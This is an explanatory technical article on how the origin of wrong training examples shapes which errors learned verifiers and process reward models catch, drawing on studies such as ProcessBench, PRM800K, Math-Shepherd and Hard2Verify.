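# How the source of wrong examples determines which errors a verifier catches

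## What a verifier learns from wrong answers

In machine learning, a verifier is a model that judges whether an answer to a question is correct. The answer comes from another model, the generator, which might solve mathematics problems, write code or summarise documents. A verifier learns from examples of right and wrong answers. The wrong ones, which researchers call negative examples, can come from a weak or strong model, from a person or program that damages correct answers, or from a model trained to fool the verifier. A verifier that has learned to recognise one kind of mistake may not recognise another.

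An early use of verifiers with language models was to choose among sampled answers. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI trained a verifier to judge a model's solutions to grade-school math problems. At test time, they generated many solutions to each problem and kept the one the verifier ranked highest, a procedure now known as best-of-N. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a closely related method, rejection sampling, in which the generator keeps producing answers until the verifier accepts one.

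Verifiers also supply the reward when developers train a generator by reinforcement learning. The generator, called the policy in this setting, writes answers, the verifier scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy's weights to make higher-scoring answers more likely. People who check model output by hand use verifiers too. A critic is a verifier that describes what is wrong with an answer, so the reviewer has a specific claim to check.

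Process reward models are verifiers that score each step of a solution instead of only the whole. In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) list three uses for these models: choosing among finished solutions, guiding a search through unfinished ones, and training. They also say learned verifiers contributed to gold-level performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and to solutions to open research problems.

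A verifier's detection rate is the share of incorrect answers it rejects, and its acceptance rate is the share of correct answers it accepts. (*Variation in Verification*, by Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), uses the older names, true negative rate and true positive rate.) Judging a verifier takes both rates, since one that rejects everything detects every error. The two kinds of mistake also have different consequences. Balcan and colleagues point out that a system that accepts a wrong step then builds on it, while one that rejects a right step can often have the generator try again.

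### How training works

The developer collects questions $x$, gathers answers $y$ to each, and attaches a label $c(x,y)$, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. Training then adjusts the verifier's score $v(x,y)$, a number between 0 and 1, to minimise the expected loss

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q(y\mid x)}\big[-c(x,y)\log v(x,y)-(1-c(x,y))\log(1-v(x,y))\big].$$

The expression in brackets is the cross-entropy loss. It is close to zero when the score matches the label and grows without limit as the score approaches the wrong label. The choice of negative examples affects the objective through the training mixture $q(y\mid x)$, which is the probability that answer $y$ appears in training for question $x$.

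To train an outcome reward model, the developer labels each whole solution by its final answer alone, so a solution that reaches the right number through bad reasoning counts as correct. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces this kind of model back to work at OpenAI. A process reward model needs a label for every step, which takes more work. In *ScalePRM* (2025), a language model with 14 billion parameters writes eight solutions to each problem, and another with 32 billion judges every step without seeing the reference answer.

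### Where the wrong answers come from

A weak model's natural errors, the mistakes it makes while trying to answer correctly, are easy to collect in bulk. If a small model gets half its problems wrong, two samples yield one error on average, and a script can label the answers if there is an answer key.

Natural errors from a strong model cost more to collect. A model that is right 95% of the time makes about one error in every twenty answers, and each answer costs more, so developers look for harder questions. The hardest questions may have no answer key. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test set of frontier models' solutions to open-ended mathematics problems, used human annotators to judge the solutions step by step.

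A program, a person or a prompted model can plant an error in a correct answer. The error's location is then already known, so labelling it takes almost no extra work. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) build a scorer for image captions this way in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*. Their program edits real captions, for example by changing a red fence to a blue one, and makes 22,000 training pairs in ten seconds on one processor core. Skilled people cost far more than a script, and a prompted model's edits need checking because some will leave the answer correct.

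Adversarial errors come from a model trained or selected to get past the verifier. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) presents a way to search for them. A reward model steers a language model towards responses that score highly but belong to the class people would reject, and a second term in the objective keeps the text fluent. This source needs computing time and trustworthy labels from outside the verifier, since an answer may convince the verifier because it is right.

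Researchers also distinguish errors by how closely their source matches the model the verifier will judge. An on-policy error is a natural error made by that model at the stage of training when the verifier will judge it. All other errors are off-policy. Reinforcement learning keeps changing the model, so earlier errors become off-policy and the developer has to keep collecting new ones to maintain a set of on-policy errors.

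### Why the source can matter

Correctness depends only on the question and the answer, so "7 × 8 = 54" is wrong whoever wrote it. For any pair that the mixture $q$ can produce, the score that minimises the loss is $c(x,y)$, and $q$ affects only the pair's weight in the loss. With unlimited data and capacity, a verifier would learn the same scores from any mixture that gave every possible answer some probability.

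A verifier trained on a finite set of answers learns whatever cue separates right from wrong in that set. If most of the wrong answers contradict themselves or contain arithmetic errors, a verifier that detects only those errors will already have a low loss. The occasional coherent but mistaken argument adds too little to the total loss to have much effect on what the verifier learns.

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar failure in learned rewards for simulated robots. In one task, a robot had to feed a person with a spoon. The spoon approached the mouth from the front in most training examples, so the reward model learned to use the signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of the absolute distance, and it came to prefer a spoon behind the head. It still ordered 97.6% of held-out pairs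 correctly. Robots trained on it succeeded in 60% of trials, compared with 99% for robots trained on the true reward. Although the training set contained more than 50,000 pairs, hardly any showed what happens behind the head.

Li and colleagues trained a scorer with human captions as the good examples and a model's own captions as the bad ones. It picked the better response only 36% of the time on a general benchmark, worse than chance, apparently because it had learned differences in authorship, length and style. They also trained two scorers on separate portions of the same set of planted errors, split by how easily an image-matching model could detect them. These scorers got 59.7% and 60.3% on the general benchmark but differed by 6.4 points at spotting captions that describe things not in the picture.

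Their explanation is mathematical. For a loss that compares good and bad examples, the ideal score is, up to scale and a constant,

$$\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{\bar q(y\mid x)},$$

where $p$ is the distribution of the good examples and $\bar q$ that of the bad ones. A response scores well for being unlike the negatives, however right or wrong it is. The result assumes that the same text can turn up on both sides, as it can when nobody has checked the captions. In that case the source of negatives matters even with unlimited data.

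The source of wrong examples sometimes seems to matter little. The verifiers in *AutoPyVerifier* (2026) are small sets of executable checks learned from GPT-4.1's outputs. Many of them work well on other models' outputs, although some transfer weakly and a few make results slightly worse. A program that tests a rule of the task is presumably less likely to rely on patterns specific to one model.

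### What theory guarantees

Learning theory puts the limitation precisely. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, consider a finite class $H$ of candidate verifiers, one of which is perfect, and a distribution $D$ of labelled solutions. They show that

$$\frac{1}{\epsilon}\left(\log|H|+\log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

examples are enough to find a verifier with error at most $\epsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$. For a million candidates, 5% error and 95% confidence, that comes to about 340 solutions. But the promise covers only new solutions drawn from $D$. If a generator hears that its fourth step is wrong and rewrites it, the new solution no longer comes from $D$.

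The same paper describes a stronger kind of verifier, which rejects every faulty solution to most problems, regardless of where the solution came from. Training it requires all the correct solutions to each training problem, plus a negative example for every wrong step that could be taken at any point in them. This is feasible when steps come from a short list, but not for an argument in English, where nobody can list every wrong next sentence.

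A general bound on the damage from distribution shift, a difference between the examples in training and those in use, comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Let $S$ be the distribution in training and $T$ the distribution in use, and let $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ be the error rates of a verifier $h$ on each. Then for every $h$ in the class $H$,

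$$\varepsilon_T(h)\;\le\;\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d_{H\Delta H}(S,T)+\lambda.$$

The term $\lambda$ is the lowest combined error, $\varepsilon_S(h^*)+\varepsilon_T(h^*)$, that any single verifier $h^*$ in $H$ achieves. It is large when no verifier in the class can handle both distributions. The divergence $d_{H\Delta H}$ measures disagreement. Take two verifiers from $H$, and compare how often they disagree on answers from $S$ with how often they disagree on answers from $T$. The divergence is twice the largest such gap over all pairs. (Another version of the bound has a term for inputs that $S$ and $T$ label differently, which is zero here because correctness does not depend on who wrote the answer.)

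The proof compares the verifier $h$ with $h^*$. On $T$, the error rate of $h$ is at most the error rate of $h^*$ plus the rate at which the two disagree. Their disagreement rate on $T$ exceeds their disagreement rate on $S$ by at most half the divergence. On $S$, their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their error rates. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

It is only an upper bound because each step in its derivation can overestimate the error. Two verifiers may fail on the same answers, in which case adding their error rates counts those failures twice. The divergence also comes from the worst pair in $H$, which may not include the verifier in question. A verifier can therefore transfer well even when the right-hand side is large. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the bound becomes loose whenever a classifier can easily tell the two distributions apart.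 A small model's prose may be easy to tell from a large model's even if their mistakes are equally easy to judge. According to *ODD* (2025), the divergence is also hard to estimate, so researchers can seldom determine actual performance from such bounds.

### A worked example

Suppose that weak models' errors are 70% visible slips and 30% coherent but wrong arguments, while strong models' errors are 20% slips and 80% coherent but wrong arguments. These numbers are invented, but the direction of the change is realistic. Zhou and colleagues found that surface-level errors such as self-contradictions become rarer as generators improve.

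A verifier trained on weak models' errors catches 90% of slips and 20% of coherent errors, while one trained on strong models' errors catches 80% and 50%. Both accept the same share of correct answers. Strong models' errors are 20% slips and 80% coherent errors, so the verifier trained on weak models' errors catches 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 20% = 34% of them. The other cells are calculated the same way.

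| Detection rate | On weak models' errors | On strong models' errors |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier trained on weak models' errors | 69% | 34% |
| Verifier trained on strong models' errors | 71% | 56% |

The weak-trained verifier detects 69% of weak models' errors but only 34% of strong models' errors. Its training is partly responsible, since training on strong models' errors raises detection of those errors by 22 points, to 56%. But the strong-trained verifier still detects 15 points fewer of them than of weak models' errors (56% against 71%), because strong models' errors are harder for it to catch.

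The top row alone is not enough to establish this split. If training on strong models' errors had produced a second verifier that also caught 90% of slips and 20% of coherent errors, the top row would be the same, but the choice of training errors would have made no difference to either catch rate.

The example also shows how loose the bound can be. Suppose $H$ contains just these two verifiers, half of all answers are correct, and both verifiers accept the same 90% of the correct answers. Suppose also that the errors they catch overlap as much as possible. The weak-trained verifier then has an error rate of 20.5% in training, half the divergence is 5 points, and $\lambda$ is 46.5%. These sum to a bound of 72% on its error rate against strong models, while its true error rate against them is 38%.

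### Crossed comparisons

Separating the effect of a verifier's training errors from the difficulty of the errors it is tested on requires all four cells of the table. A crossed comparison trains verifiers on errors from several sources and tests each one on errors from every source. Most studies fill in fewer cells. For example, Zhou and colleagues found that detection fell steeply as generators grew stronger, but they used general-purpose models prompted to act as verifiers. Their result is therefore evidence about how hard the errors are to detect, not about how the choice of training errors affects detection.

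Even a full table can mislead if other factors vary with the source, as label quality often does. Errors on textbook problems are labeled using an answer key, while those on open-ended problems are labeled by tired annotators or another model, and a verifier trained on the open-ended errors may do badly because its labels are noisy. Problem difficulty is another confound, since strong models err mostly on hard problems. Zhou and colleagues addressed this by computing detection rates only on problems that every generator had answered wrong at least once.

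The verifiers should also be the same size and learn from the same number of labelled errors, which is difficult when one source costs twenty times as much as another. Changing the generator may also change whether it belongs to the verifier's model family, which can affect the comparison. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports that as models get stronger, they become less effective at verifying their own solutions and more effective at verifying those of other model families.

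Li and colleagues come close to a crossed comparison in their work on captions. They trained one kind of scorer on planted edits and another on the policy's own outputs, which an automatic check had sorted into right and wrong. The planted-edit scorers did better on a public benchmark, at 66.9% and 68.2% against 61.5%. But when the scorers chose among the policy's own captions, the one trained on the policy's errors cut the rate of captions mentioning absent objects by 5.1 points, while the planted-edit scorers did no better than taking the policy's default caption. Each kind did best on the test that resembled its training data, though the comparison is not clean. The policy's errors made up 3,462 pairs against some 60,000 planted ones, 70% of them came from question answering, and the automatic check that labelled the captions also measured success.

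## How much harder a stronger model's errors are to catch

The worked example assumed that strong models' errors are harder to detect, even for a verifier trained on them. Zhou and colleagues measured how much harder by having 15 language models check one another's answers. Fourteen were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, and the other was OpenAI's GPT-4o. The questions, which had known answers, came from 12 benchmarks and consisted of 2,347 math problems, 1,196 multiple-choice questions on college-level knowledge, and 901 questions on reasoning in ordinary language.

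The researchers had each model answer every question 64 times and measured its strength by the share of answers it got right. From each set of 64, they drew eight answers to check, four right and four wrong when the model had produced enough of both. The verifier saw the question and the answer but not the reference answer, and it wrote out its reasoning before judging the answer correct or incorrect. Each of the 15 models verified answers from all 15, including its own.

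The detection rates cover only the problems that every generator got wrong at least once. For each of these problems, the team drew one wrong answer per generator. They repeated the draw eight times and averaged the results.

With Qwen2.5-72B as the verifier, the detection rate in mathematics was 0.68 for errors by Llama-3.1-8B and 0.17 for errors by Qwen3-32B (the last number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters). Detection fell as generators grew stronger in all three subject areas and for nearly all the verifiers. Acceptance rates were mostly above 0.7 and rose towards 1.0 for the strongest generators. So the verifiers accepted more of what strong models wrote, whether it was right or wrong. Some of the fall in detection may be due to leniency towards polished answers, but yes-or-no verdicts can't distinguish that from a failure to notice the mistake.

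The trend also held for two reasoning models, which write at length before giving a verdict, and for Qwen3-235B, which is much larger than the rest. It held under two other prompts as well, one of which told the verifier to solve the problem itself before judging the answer.

### Surface errors

In one problem from the study, two people each pick one of the six smallest primes at random, and the task is to find the probability that the sum is even. Only 2 is an even prime, so the sum is even if both pick 2 (probability 1/36) or both pick odd primes (25/36), which adds up to 13/18. Llama-3.1-8B listed these cases correctly, but then added the cases with an odd sum and concluded that the sum is always even. Qwen2.5-72B caught the contradiction and worked out 13/18 itself.

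GPT-4o overlooked the case where both people pick 2 and answered 25/36. The rest of its solution was consistent with that omission. Qwen2.5-72B accepted this answer, although it had solved the same problem correctly when checking Llama's answer.

To see whether the pattern was general, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini search 98,782 wrong answers for three kinds of surface error: self-contradictions, basic mistakes of arithmetic or fact, and missing final answers. These errors were rarer in stronger generators' wrong answers, which fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. A more direct test would compare how well verifiers detect a single generator's wrong answers with and without these flaws. GPT-4.1-mini is also a language model, so it may have missed more contradictions in the strong models' answers than in the weak models'.

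### What the fall costs

Suppose a share $p$ of a generator's answers is correct, and the verifier has acceptance rate $a$ and detection rate $d$. The share of correct answers among those it accepts is

$$\frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)(1-d)}.$$

If a verifier checks 1,000 answers, half of them correct, an assumed acceptance rate of 0.9 means it accepts 450 correct answers. At a detection rate of 0.68, it also accepts 160 wrong ones, so about 74% of the accepted answers are correct. At a detection rate of 0.17, it accepts 415 wrong ones, and the share falls to about 52%, hardly better than the 50% without checking. Even an acceptance rate of 1.0 would raise that 52% only to 55%.

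When the verifier accepts an answer, the odds that the answer is correct are multiplied by $a/(1-d)$, where $a$ is the share of correct answers it accepts and $d$, the detection rate, is the share of wrong answers it rejects. This factor is 2.8 at the higher detection rate and 1.08 at the lower one. A strong generator will usually be right more than half the time, which changes how many accepted answers are correct but doesn't change this factor.

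| Correct before checking | Correct among accepted, detection 0.68 | Correct among accepted, detection 0.17 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 74% | 52% |
| 80% | 92% | 81% |
| 95% | 98% | 95% |

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* calls the difference between the accepted pool's accuracy and the generator's own accuracy verifier gain. In the half-correct example, it drops from 24 points to 2. Across 144 pairings of 12 models, verifier gain predicted how much accuracy improved when the generator kept trying until the verifier accepted an answer.

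Zhou and colleagues saw the same thing with real generators. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 points more accurate than Gemma2-9B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, its lead shrank to 2.5 points, because GPT-4o removed more of the smaller model's errors. A stronger verifier also helped little when the generators were strong. GPT-4o's gain on their answers was close to that of the far smaller Qwen2.5-7B, and neither gain exceeded about 10 points.

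In *LemmaBench* (2026), which tests research-level mathematics, human experts agreed that a proof was correct in 67–83% of the cases where a language model judge had accepted it.

Running the same verifier several times does little to catch some errors. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models the chance of wrongly accepting an error as varying from one error to the next, and for some errors it is close to 1. The paper therefore argues that developers must measure a verifier on errors from the generator it will check, since good results on synthetic errors or another model's errors may not carry over.

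### Frontier mathematics marked by experts

Zhou and colleagues decided which answers were wrong by comparing them with an answer key. *Hard2Verify* relies on expert judgement of the reasoning instead. It contains 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 recent olympiad problems. Fifty-two annotators, most with graduate degrees in mathematics or a related field, marked the 1,860 steps in these solutions. Each solution took an average of 90 minutes to mark and then went through three rounds of review.

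Claude Sonnet 4 was the weakest of the three generators, with 4 of its 72 solutions entirely correct. Claude's errors were the easiest for all three models to catch when they acted as verifiers. Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors were the hardest to catch overall, and GPT-5 detected fewer of them than of its own.

Detection also depended on the verifier's strength. Over the whole test set, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each detected about 79% of wrong steps, while Claude Sonnet 4 detected 44%. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted nearly everything, including 97.5% of correct steps, and could not identify the errors in the stronger models' solutions. Among older general-purpose models, GPT-4.1 detected 14% and Llama-3.3-70B 10%.

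This is weaker evidence about generator strength than Zhou and colleagues' comparison. There are only three generators, and they are not quite in the expected order, since GPT-5 produced more fully correct solutions than Gemini 2.5 Pro but its errors were easier to catch. The marking scheme may also exaggerate the difference. A step counts as wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake, so a solution with an early mistake contributes a long run of wrong steps, and a verifier that finds the first can reject the rest. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the most steps and had the lowest share correct.

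### A model's own errors

A verifier's ability to catch an error also depends on whether it made the error itself. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied six vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on questions about medical images. All six models judged each of 20,394 wrong answers without being told which model had written it, for a total of 122,364 judgements.

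Jin and colleagues used a regression to separate the effect of a model judging its own work from differences in how lenient verifiers are and how easy each generator's errors are to accept. All six models were more likely to accept their own errors, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. If a verifier accepts 60% of comparable errors by other models, an odds ratio of 2.32 means it would accept 78% of its own, and an odds ratio of 8.53 means it would accept 93%.

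A model that generally prefers its own answers could produce this result even if it were no worse at seeing its own mistakes. To check, the team collected 1,200 answers, half right and half wrong. The models favoured their own correct answers, but on average they favoured their own wrong answers by 7.1 points more (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 12.0). This extra preference ranged from 26 points for Gemma-4 to minus 7 for Phi-4-Multimodal, so the average is weak evidence about any one model.

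Part of the explanation is probably that the verifier makes the same mistake itself, so it has no basis for rejecting the wrong answer. When a model answered a question again without seeing its earlier wrong answer, it gave the same answer or a compatible one 79% of the time.

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, verifiers accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own, both within and across model families. A verifier's detection rate therefore depends on both the verifier and the generator, so a single ranking of generators by how hard their errors are to catch will not fit every verifier exactly.

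### Other explanations for the fall

Similarity may explain some of the drop from 0.68 to 0.17, since Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same developer and Llama-3.1-8B comes from a different one. But it can't explain the whole pattern, because detection fell for nearly all 15 verifiers, nine of which were not Qwen models.

Problem difficulty is also an unlikely cause. Besides using the same problems for every generator, Zhou and colleagues looked for a relationship between difficulty and detection and found no consistent one among the ordinary models. (The two reasoning models did detect more errors on easier problems.)

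Wrong answer keys are a more serious worry. When the key is wrong, a correct answer can count as an error, and a verifier that accepts it seems to have missed an error. If 2% of keys are wrong, a model that is right half the time will have about 51 apparent errors in 100 answers, one of which is actually correct, while a model that is right 95% of the time will have about seven, two of which are actually correct. The stronger model's errors would therefore look harder to catch than they are.

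Zhou and colleagues rechecked apparent errors in mathematics with several answer-matching programs and two language models. This catches correct answers that were marked wrong because of their format, but not errors in the answer key. Their selection of problems could even raise the share with wrong keys, because a problem with a wrong key can easily look like one that every model got wrong.

But the same selection limits the damage, since each generator contributes one apparent error per problem. Suppose a fifth of the keys in the subset were wrong and Qwen3-32B's answers to those problems were all correct. Suppose also that the verifier caught 68% of its real errors and accepted 90% of its correct answers. The measured detection rate would be

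$$0.8\times0.68+0.2\times0.1\approx0.56.$$

Nearly nine-tenths of the keys would have to be wrong to bring it down to 0.17. Wrong keys could make the fall look somewhat steeper than it is, but they could hardly cause it on their own. The expert marking in *Hard2Verify* also supports this conclusion.

These comparisons by generator measure how hard errors are to catch, not the effect of training, since nobody trained the verifiers on a chosen set of errors. But general-purpose models have learned from mistakes in their training data, and if most of those were simple slips, training on better examples might remove some of the measured difficulty.

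### Newer models

Detecting errors is still a problem for 2026 models, but the evidence from them is less informative about the effect of generator strength. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts mark 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level, then asked current models to judge them.

| Verifier | Acceptance rate on valid proofs | Detection rate on invalid proofs |
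|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest reasoning setting) | 79% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | 38% |

If half the proofs were valid, 75% of the proofs GPT-5.5 accepted would be valid, compared with 61% for Claude Opus 4.8. Skill at writing proofs does not explain the verifiers' ranking. Claude Opus 4.8 was better than DeepSeek-V4-Pro at writing proofs for the undergraduate problems and equally good on the doctoral ones, yet it rejected only about half as many invalid proofs. Detection rates based on verdicts alone also overstate how well the verifiers identify errors. GPT-5.5's rate fell to 55% when a rejection counted only if its explanation agreed with the experts'.

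These rates pool proofs from different generators, so they don't show whether the stronger generators' errors were harder to catch. The proofs are also harder to judge than a random sample, because Kong and colleagues favoured those on which a smaller model's repeated verdicts disagreed.

In October 2026, the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) still cited the fall from 0.68 to 0.17 for the effect of generator strength. It notes that such figures come from fixed sets of answers, whereas in reinforcement learning the generator keeps changing. Fixed tests may therefore understate how often a generator in training produces errors that its verifier accepts, though according to the review nobody has measured this directly.

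Kong and colleagues also trained a verifier on about 2,000 expert-marked proofs and 1,200 repaired ones. On held-out proofs it scored 82.1 on a measure that combines acceptance and detection, well above GPT-5.5's score. The system checks each proof eight times and accepts it only if all eight checks pass, so training may not explain the whole difference. The result still suggests that a verifier can exceed a prompted model's detection rate on difficult proofs.

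## Process reward models for mathematics

Cobbe and colleagues trained their verifiers with on-policy negative examples, which were mistakes made by the same generator whose solutions the verifiers would later check. They fine-tuned a language model on grade-school math problems, had it write 100 solutions to each training problem, and labelled each solution by whether its final answer was correct.

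A generator with 6 billion parameters, using a verifier to choose among 100 of its solutions, slightly outperformed one with 175 billion that answered once. A small verifier could also rank a much larger generator's solutions well. Cobbe and colleagues suspected that verifiers often relied on rough cues that separate one generator's right answers from its wrong ones. Accuracy fell when the verifier chose among more than about 400 solutions, probably because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly.

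### Choosing convincing mistakes

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, deliberately collected wrong solutions of that kind. A model fine-tuned from GPT-4 generated solutions to problems from MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. People marked the solutions step by step and stopped at the first mistake. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on solutions to 12,000 problems.

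Many wrong solutions contain mistakes that a verifier already detects, so labelling them adds little. For most of the dataset, the researchers therefore used the current verifier to score many solutions to each problem, and sent annotators the "convincing" ones, which scored highly but ended in a wrong answer. They retrained the verifier on the new labels and repeated the process. The mistakes arose naturally in attempts at a correct answer, but were selected adversarially.

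In a smaller experiment, Lightman and colleagues measured the benefit of training on convincing wrong answers, using a large verifier instead of annotators to label the solutions. A small verifier scored 1,000 solutions per problem. Four-fifths of the new training set were the wrong answers it scored as most convincing, and the rest were the most convincing of the remaining solutions. Training on this set was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as training on randomly chosen solutions.

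Both conditions used the same generator, problems and labeller, so the gain came from the choice of solutions. But the test solutions came from that generator too, so the result doesn't show whether training on one model's convincing mistakes helps a verifier catch another model's.

### Step labels without annotators

Few research groups can pay for 800,000 human labels. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a model to estimate the labels instead. A model called the completer finishes the solution several times from the step being labeled, and a script compares the final answers with the answer key. The soft label is the share of completions that reach the right answer. The hard label is 1 if any completion does and 0 otherwise.

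*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes a faulty solution to a problem that asks for the whole number $n$ between 0 and 180 for which $\cos n^\circ=\cos 568^\circ$. The solver correctly reduces 568° to 208°, then wrongly writes that $\cos 208^\circ=\cos(-28^\circ)$ and answers 28. The right answer is 152.

Suppose a completer continues from the false equation eight times. Seven completions reach the wrong answer, 28, and one uses the fact that $\cos 208^\circ$ is negative to recover the right answer. The soft label is 1/8, but the hard label is 1, so the training set records a false step as correct.

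If each completion independently succeeds with probability $r$, the hard label marks the step correct with probability

$$1-(1-r)^8.$$

A completer that recovers from this mistake 10% of the time would label the false step as correct 57% of the time. The formula also applies to correct steps in problems that are too hard for the completer. If it can finish the solution from a correct step only 5% of the time, it will label that step as incorrect with probability $0.95^8$, or 66%. A stronger completer mislabels fewer correct steps, but it may mislabel more false ones because it recovers from mistakes more often.

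Requiring more successful completions would protect against lucky recoveries, but it would also label more correct steps as wrong. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tried thresholds from one to seven successes out of eight. The verifiers got worse as the threshold rose, so the researchers kept it at one.

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* that the underlying problem is that these labels depend on which model completes the solution, even though a step's correctness doesn't. They use a language model to look for places where a solution later corrects itself, since self-correction makes wrong steps look better than they are. Math-Shepherd's data therefore contains the solver's mistakes, but whether each one is labelled as a mistake depends on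 the completer.

### ProcessBench

Zheng and colleagues built ProcessBench to test whether verifiers can find the first mistake in a solution. It has 3,400 solutions: 400 to problems from GSM8K, the grade-school set that Cobbe and colleagues released, and 1,000 each from MATH and two harder sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, wrote the solutions. The researchers picked equal numbers with right and wrong final answers.

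Three experts with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics looked for the first wrong step in each solution. If they disagreed, up to two more experts joined until three agreed. If no three agreed, the team dropped the solution. It dropped about 30% of solutions overall, so the benchmark probably lacks some of the subtlest errors.

A verifier must identify the first wrong step or report that there is none. Its score is the harmonic mean of the share of faulty solutions in which it locates the first error and the share of correct solutions it accepts. Locating an error is harder than detecting one, because a verifier that rejects a faulty solution but identifies the wrong step gets no credit.

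The open process reward models tested included Math-Shepherd's, one from the company Skywork, and two from RLHFlow. RLHFlow is an open-source project that followed Math-Shepherd's method, using solutions by Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. Zheng and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on PRM800K as a simple baseline.

| Verifier | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
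| Math-Shepherd | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| RLHFlow (Mistral solutions) | 50.4 | 33.4 | 13.8 | 15.8 | 28.4 |
| RLHFlow (DeepSeek solutions) | 38.8 | 33.8 | 16.9 | 16.9 | 26.6 |
| Skywork, 7B | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
| PRM800K baseline | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| o1-mini, prompted | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

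Skywork's verifier narrowly beat the baseline on GSM8K, but the baseline did much better than every other process reward model on the two hardest sets. Every verifier did worse on those sets than on GSM8K, including the prompted models, which had no special training on step labels.

Zheng and colleagues left four of the less accurate models out of the harder sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, so the solutions in those sets came from stronger models on average. Those four had written 46% of the faulty solutions in GSM8K and 36% of those in MATH. The decline across the table could therefore come partly from stronger models' mistakes and partly from harder problems.

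Scores for each generator would help separate the two, but Zheng and colleagues report only how many solutions each generator wrote. The data include the generator of every solution, so other researchers could calculate the scores. GSM8K would help little here, since it has only two faulty solutions by Qwen2.5-72B and four by Qwen2.5-Math-72B, while Omni-MATH has about 90 from each.

### Easy problems, weak solvers and noisy labels

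PRM800K differs from Math-Shepherd's data in several ways: a stronger model wrote the solutions, people labelled the steps, and the selection favoured convincing mistakes. The problems also differ, though less than one might expect.

*R-PRM* (2025) reports that most open process reward models learned only from GSM8K and MATH. These easier training problems may contribute to the models' trouble with olympiad problems, but they can't explain why the verifier trained on PRM800K kept much more of its score on the harder sets than the others did, because PRM800K also contains only MATH problems.

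Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba ran the most useful comparison of the other two explanations. They had Qwen2-Math models write solutions, then labelled the steps in two ways. In one version, Qwen2.5-Math models completed each solution repeatedly, as in Math-Shepherd. In the other, Qwen2.5-72B read the solution and judged each step. The table compares verifiers trained on these two datasets with those trained on Math-Shepherd's data and on PRM800K.

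| Solutions written by | Steps labelled by | ProcessBench average | Omni-MATH errors located | Correct Omni-MATH solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, older open models (Math-Shepherd) | Completions | 28.9 | 4% | 95% |
| Qwen2-Math | Completions | 40.1 | 12% | 54% |
| Qwen2-Math | Qwen2.5-72B | 46.5 | 22% | 95% |
| Model fine-tuned from GPT-4 (PRM800K) | People | 56.5 | 30% | 86% |

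The middle rows differ only in their labels. Replacing completion labels with judged labels raised the average by 6.4 points, 39% of the 16.4-point gap between the completion-labelled version and PRM800K. On GSM8K, which has easier problems, judged labels lowered the score by 13 points. On the harder OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, they raised it by 20 and 16 points, closing about two-thirds of the gap to PRM800K.

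The formula for hard labels would predict this. Completers rarely fail on grade-school problems, but on difficult ones they often fail to finish a correct partial solution, so the verifier learns to reject correct steps. On Omni-MATH, the verifier trained on completion labels rejected nearly half the correct solutions and located only 12% of the errors.

Label noise probably explains more than this comparison shows, because the judge also makes mistakes. Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions where the judge and the completions agreed on where the error was, which removed about 60% of the data. A verifier trained on the remaining 40% was about as good as the one trained on all the judged data.

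The first two rows give a rough upper limit on the effect of solver strength. Moving from Math-Shepherd's solutions to Qwen2-Math's raised the average by 11.2 points, but the completer also became stronger and the dataset nearly doubled in size. If those other changes did not lower the average, better solvers added at most 11.2 points. On the hardest sets, much of the change was that the verifier rejected more solutions. On OlympiadBench, the share of errors located rose by 5 points, while the share of correct solutions accepted fell by 52.

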